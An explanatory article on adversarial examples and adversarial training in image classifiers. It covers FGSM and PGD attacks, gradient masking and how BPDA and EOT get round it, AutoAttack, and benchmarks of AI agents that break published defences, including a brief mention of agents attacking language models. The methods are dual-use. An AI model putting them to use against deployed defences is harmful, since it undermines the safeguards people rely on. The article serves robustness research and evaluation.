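# Why adversarial examples are hard to defend against in deep networks: adversarial training research around 2021

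## What adversarial examples and adversarial training are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Usually, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then labels it as something else, often with high confidence. Networks that detect objects or divide an image into regions have the same weakness, but most research on defences uses image classifiers, where success and failure are easy to count.

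The main defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples while the network trains and teaches it to label them correctly. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, a survey by Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), noted that one version of it had become the standard way to defend a classifier. Networks trained with that version still mislabelled about half of the attacked images on a common test set of small colour images.

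### Classifiers, losses and layers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. Each number is between 0 and 255, and researchers usually rescale it to between 0 and 1. The network computes a score for each class, turns the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable class.

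A loss function measures how wrong the network's answer is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine what it computes. To decide which way to adjust them, the training program calculates a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The same calculation can produce a gradient with respect to the input, which gives the same information for each pixel value. Most attacks depend on this second gradient, which ordinary training doesn't use.

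Between its input and output, a network has intermediate layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. In a convolutional network, the type used for most of the results below, a layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of where its pattern occurs. One network that researchers have often used in robustness experiments has 16 filters in its first stage and 640 in its last. A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to compute, such as an edge or a texture. It may or may not correspond to a single channel.

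A few datasets recur in this literature. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 for validation. CIFAR-10 became the main testing ground for defences because it is hard enough to be interesting but still small enough that researchers can train on it many times.

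### The discovery

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r, measured by Euclidean length, that would make the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. An exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of altered pictures, a well-known ImageNet classifier labelled visibly unrelated objects as ostriches.

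Two of their observations still matter for defence. First, random noise does far less harm than a chosen perturbation. When they added enough noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still classified about half correctly. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Second, adversarial examples often transferred, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fooled another that had a different number of layers or was trained on a separate half of the data. The errors therefore could not be accidents of a single training run, and an attacker did not need access to the target network.

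### What an attacker may do, and how researchers keep score

A defence can only be judged against a stated limit on the attacker, since anyone who can repaint the whole image can fool any classifier. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and it needs a norm to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual one on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, the attacker can change one value by half its range, or every value by about 0.009 on a 0–1 scale. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, well above that budget, so a network that resists attacks in one norm may fail in the other.

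Both norms are proxies for whether the picture still looks the same to a person. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, said that robustness in the ℓ∞ norm is not an end goal for secure machine learning. They used it because it is a standard model that can reveal a defence's failures.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has only partial information and may, for instance, build adversarial examples on a substitute network and rely on them to fool the target network too. Researchers generally test defences against white-box attacks because they think a defence should not depend on secrecy.

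Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower the measured figure.

### Why small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that even a simple linear model has adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. Researchers had first attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

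A linear model computes its score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. To raise the score as far as an ℓ∞ budget allows, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every one of these small changes now pushes the same way, and the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Take a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 inputs, let each weight have size 0.01, and set ε to 8/255. The shift is

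3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96,

although no pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Suppose that the model picks between two classes and that a score of 0.5 means a 62% probability for the right one. Pushed down by 0.96, the score becomes −0.46, the probability falls to 39%, and the answer flips.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this model's score. If the sign of each change is random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is ε times 0.01 times the square root of 3,072, or about 0.017. An attacker who chooses the signs can shift the score 55 times as far, and this ratio grows with the size of the image. For an ImageNet image at the usual resolution, which has about 150,000 input values, an attacker with the same ε would shift the score by 47 if the weights were the same size.

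Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build deep networks, which are nonlinear, from parts that behave in very linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around each image, an attack that treats it as exactly linear should work while needing little computation, and it did. Near-linearity explains why ordinary networks are easy to attack, but the explanation has limits, because training a network against the linear attack did not make it safe.

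### Attacks in one step and in many

The cheap attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Write θ for the network's weights, y for the true label and L for the loss. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

FGSM takes a single gradient computation. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, no other allowed change could raise it further. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a large budget that still leaves the digits readable to people, FGSM raised the error rate of one type of neural network to 89.4%. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of them.

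Where the loss curves, one long step in a straight line can overshoot or miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and looks at the gradient afresh after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the budget if a step takes it outside. For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each pixel. If a pixel began at 100 and the budget is 8, clipping keeps its value between 92 and 108. A second clip keeps values between 0 and 255. The attack commonly starts from a random point within the budget, and a thorough attacker runs it from several starting points and keeps the result that is worst for the model. Although the method is called projected gradient descent, it increases the loss, which is the same as descending the negative of the loss.

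### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. The idea of minimising a worst case goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and others had already applied it to neural networks, but their paper made it the common language of the field:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

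The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss on this image as large as possible while the network is held fixed. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data (the E in the formula), as small as possible. Standard training uses the same formula without the inner maximum. If a defender could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, no attack method would work within the budget.

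Nobody can solve the inner maximization problem exactly for a large network. The loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, and finding the highest is computationally intractable in general. Adversarial training therefore uses an attack to approximate the maximum, and the quality of the defence depends on how good the approximation is.

Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD is a good attack. For individual test images, they started it from 100,000 random points and recorded the final loss of each run. The runs ended about as far apart as random points within the allowed perturbation range, yet their final losses fell within a narrow band with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations, so a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all such attacks. They noted that their search could have missed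 isolated points with higher loss.

In the outer problem, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the worst-case loss, but the worst-case point moves as the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that for a smooth loss, the gradient computed at the exact worst-case point still gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Real networks don't strictly meet either condition, because their losses have kinks and attacks find the worst-case point only approximately. In practice, the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

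### Why training on one-step examples failed

Researchers have trained networks on adversarial examples since they first described them. Szegedy and colleagues mixed them into the training data of a small digit classifier and reduced its test error to below 1.2%, against 1.6% with ordinary regularisation. They saw the gain only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images, and perturbations at higher layers seemed more useful. Goodfellow and colleagues could not confirm this. Their networks had no upper bound on hidden-unit activations, and training made the activations so large that a fixed perturbation no longer mattered. They advised perturbing the input, as most later work did.

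FGSM made adversarial training computationally practical. When Goodfellow's digit classifier was trained with half the loss on clean images and half on FGSM examples, its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied one-step training to ImageNet using a close relative of FGSM. With each pixel changed by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy on one-step examples rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, nearly the network's accuracy on clean images. But under an iterative attack, the same network's accuracy was 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of an undefended network.

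Networks trained on plain FGSM examples could even score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so predictable that the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared with an iterative attack, whose output varies more.

Tramèr and colleagues explained the wider failure of one-step adversarial training. A network can reach a low loss on one-step examples by becoming robust, so that no perturbation within the allowed size does much harm. It can also do so by curving the loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there no longer points towards the harmful perturbations. The one-step attack then produces weak examples and the training loss is low, but strong examples still exist. This fault is known as gradient masking, because the defence only makes the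 gradients less useful to the attacker. The best evidence came from an ImageNet network with one-step training. Examples computed with full access to that network caused a 26.6% error rate, while examples computed on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. If the defended network's own gradients had been informative, full access would have produced the stronger attack.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network during FGSM training at ε = 8/255. For about twenty passes through the data, the network became more robust, reaching 40.1% accuracy under PGD. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD dropped to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also tested how linear the loss was locally by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point, and the agreement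 between the two collapsed at the same time. FGSM finds the worst case only where the loss is close to linear, and FGSM training had made the loss highly nonlinear near the images.

One-step training can produce some robustness. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget instead of from the clean image. This alone raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 44% on CIFAR-10, and a somewhat longer step raised it to 46%. They thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed. Their experiments suggest that it helps by making the average perturbation shorter, because the linear approximation is better over a shorter distance. When they cut the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without randomness, they got almost the same robustness as with a random start, 45.4%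 against 45.6%. The random start also stopped working at larger budgets, with accuracy under attack falling to 0% again at 10/255.

The pattern also appears outside CIFAR-10. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) benchmarked five systems that detect AI-altered faces. Against detectors trained on FGSM examples, FGSM succeeded at most 1.4% of the time, but PGD succeeded between 8% and 72% of the time. When the detectors were trained on PGD examples instead, FGSM still succeeded against four of the five in a quarter to two-fifths of cases, so training on the stronger attack does not always protect against the weaker one.

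### The 2017 method and its result

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem and trained only on the attacked images, leaving the clean ones out. On CIFAR-10 their training loop ran as follows, with sizes on the 0–255 scale:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, using the network's present weights. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it back to within 8 of the original.
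4. Repeat the third step until seven steps are complete.
5. Give the network the altered images with their correct labels, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower the loss.
6. Go on to the next batch, and attack the updated network from scratch.

Adversarial training has to keep generating new examples because each weight update changes which perturbations do harm, so a fixed set would soon be out of date. This makes the method slow, since a seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to every update. Wong and colleagues listed the original training time as almost 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, although they cut a comparable seven-step run to 69 minutes with modern techniques for fast training.

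The field used the resulting network's figures as its starting point. All rows are for CIFAR-10, and those with an attack use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD with 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD with 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD with 7 steps, transferred from a copy with standard training | 86.0% |

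With standard training, the same architecture reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images but only 3.5% under PGD, so adversarial training greatly improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy. The white-box rows also show how much measured robustness depends on the attack used, since the same network scored ten points lower against twenty steps than against one. This is one reason researchers later agreed on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as the common test. The transfer rows show that an attacker with only an undefended copy of the network gains almost nothing.

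Network size also affected accuracy. A network a tenth as wide had 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under PGD. On MNIST, very small networks that could learn the digits under standard training gave every image the same label under PGD training. Mądry and colleagues reasoned that separating whole boxes of perturbed images requires a more complicated boundary than separating single points, and therefore a larger network.

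Mądry and colleagues' MNIST result looked much closer to a solution, with 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, at a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Tramèr and colleagues cautioned against reading much into it. The digits are almost purely black and white, so rounding each pixel to black or white removes most perturbations and gives similar robustness without adversarial training. This does not work for natural colour images. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 figures "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve them. They published both models and invited others to break them.

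## Attacks on published defences, and why adversarial training remained

Other researchers took up that invitation, and they also tested many defences published without one. They study how a defence works, preferably using its original code and weights, then build an attack for it and measure robust accuracy again under the budget used in the original paper. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

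Testing a defence against attacks can refute it but cannot prove it robust, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure. If a new attack cuts a reported accuracy of 60% to 5%, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on the attacked images. The true figure could still be far lower than 60% even if the attack leaves accuracy unchanged. Researchers therefore try to use an adaptive attack, which they design after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

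### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They left out two defences that came with proofs and one whose authors claimed only black-box security, which left nine papers with claims of white-box robustness. Because they took a whole year's papers, their result does not depend on having chosen weak targets.

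Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.031, or about 8/255, except in the last row, where it was 0.015.

| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Kind of masking | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
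| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from neighbouring examples | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in each layer | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
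| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable images | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest output of a generative network | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on examples computed on an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |

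The original papers had reported much higher figures, 46% for PixelDefend and 32.8% for random resizing under the strongest attack its paper tested. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy only because its search for the nearest generated image is imperfect. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, and a perfect search would have passed these to the classifier unchanged.

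### Three kinds of gradient masking and how to get round them

Athalye and colleagues used "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking caused by a defence's design, rather than masking that a network learns during training, as in one-step adversarial training.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because some step of the defence has no useful derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. For example, thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. The encoding stays the same if the value rises to 0.69, but one digit flips just past 0.70. Between these jumps the derivative is zero, so a gradient attack gets no direction to move in.

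The remedy is to give the attacker a differentiable stand-in for the blocked step. A program computes a gradient in two passes: the forward pass runs the image through the network, and the backward pass works out the derivatives from the output back to the input. The attacker leaves the true defence in place in the forward pass and uses the stand-in only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each sudden step with a ramp. Many other defences clean the image before classifying it, for instance with JPEG compression. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, then g(x) looks much like x, and the attacker can simply treat the derivative of g as 1:

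∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ f, evaluated at the cleaned image g(x)

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps, but over many steps the errors matter little. Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes worked far less well and sometimes failed completely, because the attacker was then working against a different network.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. A gradient computed for one random choice may point the wrong way for the next. The remedy is to average. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

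∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws several random choices at each step, computes a gradient for each and moves in the average direction. Ten draws per step gave useful gradients against stochastic activation pruning. Xie and colleagues, who proposed the random-resizing defence, had considered an attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". They instead tested an attack on a small fixed set of choices, and its perturbations fitted that set too closely. EOT reduced the defence's accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

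Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long computation before it classifies, such as a generative network applied repeatedly. The gradient is then a product of many factors. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.9, less than 0.00003 of it remains. BPDA also worked against one such defence, PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues described a third remedy, reparameterization, in which the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged. The attacker can then search over z without computing gradients through the cleaning step.

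They also listed signs that should make a reader suspect masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

If an attacker with more power or information does no better than one with less, the stronger attack cannot be working properly. The thermometer-encoding paper reported such a result. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

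Adversarial training showed none of these signs. It changes only the network's weights, so the finished classifier has no added cleaning step, randomness or long computation in front of it. Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks on the list. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the network, they found adversarial examples for some images but could not contradict the published figures. They added that others had found the method hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited protection in other norms. Cascade adversarial training had also been tested with a strong attack, but its reported accuracy was only 16%, while Mądry and colleagues' method kept over 70% at the same budget.

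### Thirteen defences whose authors had tried to break them

After 2018, researchers began to test their own defences more seriously. The share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the newer defences were robust. The team chose thirteen from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, selecting for variety before they knew which ones would fail. They circumvented all thirteen with well-known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams replied and confirmed that the new measurements were accurate.

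One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs, a tenth of them in the version tested, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the network's scores jump. The paper that proposed it reported 13.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Its strongest black-box test was a transfer attack from a separately trained copy.

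Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps, compared with at most 40 in the original test. The loss fluctuated, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient was therefore correct only on the flat stretch around the current input and gave no information about the scores beyond it. So they followed the average slope over a wider area, which they estimated from 20,000 random perturbations about as large as the attack budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the network with standard training and 0.16% for the one with adversarial training.

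In another of the thirteen defences, based on error-correcting codes, the masking was accidental. The defence gives each class a codeword, a string of ones and zeros, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. It then picks the class whose codeword is closest to the predicted string, so a few wrong digits should not change the result. The paper reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure revealed the problem. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn every image the same flat grey, and no classifier could then be right on more than a tenth of a ten-class test set.

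The result came from the code, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results to probabilities and took another logarithm to compute the loss. Computers carry out this sequence very inaccurately. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and changed the loss, and accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, started the attack five times from random points and kept any successful adversarial example found along the way. This brought accuracy below 5%.

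Some of the other attacks were even simpler. One defence, which trains several networks to disagree in how they rank the wrong classes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. That evaluation stopped the attack after 10 steps, before it had converged. Making the steps three times as long reduced accuracy to 26%, and taking 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Restarts and a second kind of attack reduced it to zero.

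Not every defence's accuracy fell to zero under attack. Mixup inference, which blends each test image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that its underlying network had without blending. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that some of the ideas behind these defences might still improve robustness in another form, although nobody had yet shown this with a strong attack.

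### AutoAttack

Many of these failures came from badly tuned attacks, which suggested that a good attack with no settings to tune would catch most of them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack for this purpose. It has four parts:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step and goes back to the best image so far. It uses the cross-entropy loss.
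- APGD-DLR works the same way with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD looks for the worst perturbation within the budget.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients at all.

The second loss corrects a fault in the first. If a network multiplies all its class scores by 100, its answers stay the same, but the probability of the top class comes so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. PGD then stops moving and the network looks robust. Croce and Hein's loss, called the difference of logits ratio, is in its basic form

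DLR = −(z_y − highest score among the other classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy, APGD-CE alone left 79.7%, but the full AutoAttack left 40.2%.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Different attacks often succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool 40 images out of 100, with no overlap, testing with either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but the true figure is at most 20%.

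Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent conference papers. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and the exception differed by only 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8 of those. Accuracy also fell in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven. The largest drop was from 64.25% to zero, for an MNIST network. Networks with ordinary adversarial training usually lost only a few points. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

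Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues agreed that such tools are useful but argued that no automatic tool can evaluate every defence, because someone can always design a weak defence that happens to stop a known attack. The k-Winners-Take-All defence supports their argument. AutoAttack reduced one such network's accuracy under attack from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, which is enough to discredit the original figure, but the hand-built attack reduced it to almost zero.

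### Detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Most detectors have failed because they look for features of the attacks their designers tried, and an attacker who knows the detector can avoid those features. One detector in Tramèr and colleagues' study added random noise to an image and checked how far the class scores moved. PGD examples stood out because the network was unusually confident about them. Examples with the smallest possible perturbation stood out because they lay so close to the boundary between classes that noise pushed them back over it. The detector's reported detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 17% by changing each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacks,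 though it still rejected some clean images by mistake. A second, similar detector also caught none of their attacks. A third, which used adversarial training for the detectors themselves, was more resistant. With a 5% rate of false alarms, its robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other.

### Purification since 2022

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had tried to clean images with generative networks, and better generative networks revived the idea. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images over many small steps. The adversarial perturbation is meant to disappear along with the noise, so that the classifier needs no adversarial training. DiffPure combines two of the obstacles from 2018, randomness and a very long computation,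 so an attacker can easily miscalculate its gradients.

The early figures were high. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a comparison table by Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) lists DiffPure at 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. The table also lists, at 70.47%, a defence from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, a 2023 paper by Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim on how to test such defences.

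Like earlier defences, purification, the most prominent alternative to adversarial training, proved much less robust in later tests than first reported. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), in its review of the literature on testing, describes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues that found two faults in the earlier evaluations. The attacks had used flawed gradients through the diffusion steps, and the testers had drawn too few samples of the defence's randomness. With both faults corrected, the robustness of diffusion-based purification collapsed, even when the defence classified several cleaned copies of each image and took a majority vote. A second group independently confirmed the result. BPDA and EOT had addressed the same two problems in 2018.

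### A 2026 claim of robustness without adversarial training

Habibi and colleagues replaced a network's usual units with oscillators, small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment, on the theory that a disturbance to a few of them will die out. They first trained the network to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trained it on labels in the ordinary way. They used neither adversarial training nor purification. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 86.8% clean accuracy and 76.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, under the randomised version of AutoAttack with 20 draws per gradient.

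They ran several checks for gradient masking, with mixed results. Accuracy under PGD fell from 79.8% with 10 steps to 76.1% with 100, so longer attacks found more adversarial examples. Square Attack left accuracy at 81.8%, higher than the white-box attacks did. Both results are what should happen when gradients are useful. But adversarial examples computed on a separate network, an ordinary ResNet-50, reduced accuracy to 70.6%. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack being stronger than a white-box one as a warning sign. On Mądry and colleagues' network, transferred examples had done far less harm than white-box PGD.

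Any white-box attacker can also submit transferred images, so the network's robust accuracy cannot be above 70.6%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledged that stronger adaptive attacks might lower it further. Oscillators without the predictive training kept 65.0% accuracy under the white-box attack and 67.1% under transfer, so the white-box attack was the stronger of the two, as is normal. Adding the predictive training raised the white-box figure by 11.7 points but the transfer figure by only 3.5. Part of the apparent gain from predictive training may therefore come from gradients that are less useful to the attacker.

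Another reason for caution is that the robustness appeared only when each oscillator had two dimensions. With four, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggested that extra dimensions let perturbations escape the pull of neighbouring oscillators, but they had not yet tested this explanation. The 2018 and 2020 studies suggest that an attack other researchers design specifically for this network would settle whether the robustness is real.

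### AI agents that build attacks

Adaptive attacks take expert time, so most defences are never tested against one. AI agents could change this, and *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well they carry out such attacks. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, plus 24 simpler versions that two researchers had written as exercises for a self-study course. Of 211 suitable papers with public code, the great majority had code that would not run after a few hours' effort. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unmodified images.

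In the published version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, the most of any single model they named, and 79% of the exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

The preprint shows where agents got stuck. Carlini, Rando and colleagues divided the work into four steps and counted how many of the 51 real defences their best agent at the time got through each:

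| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence and read out its class probabilities | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Find adversarial examples with one FGSM step | 13 |
| Extend this to PGD | 11 |

Much of the agents' difficulty was ordinary software work. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of one programming library, because the agents kept calling functions it did not have. Gradient masking also stopped them. One agent wrote its own gradient for a step with no derivative, but this gradient returned the sum of the pixels. It ran without an error but was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right correction.

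These figures come from models that were current in early and mid-2025. AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so they can probably break a larger share of defences today. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised white-box attacks on language models without human help, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Their argument applies to a fixed tool such as AutoAttack, which runs the same attacks on every defence, but less clearly to an agent that can read the code and change its plan.

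### Why adversarial training's figures held

On CIFAR-10, the most robust networks in Croce and Hein's tests all used some form of adversarial training. On MNIST, the most robust was a network trained to give provable guarantees. Several defences that had been reported as more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network turned out to be much less robust. Adding another defence to adversarial training often made the network less robust too. Adversarial training alone kept over 40% accuracy under attack, but on the same architecture it kept only 30% with thermometer encoding, 0.16% with k-Winners-Take-All, and 32% with a method that drops and rebuilds random pixels. This is probably because the added defence hides the gradient, so the network trains on weak adversarial examples, as it does in one-step training.

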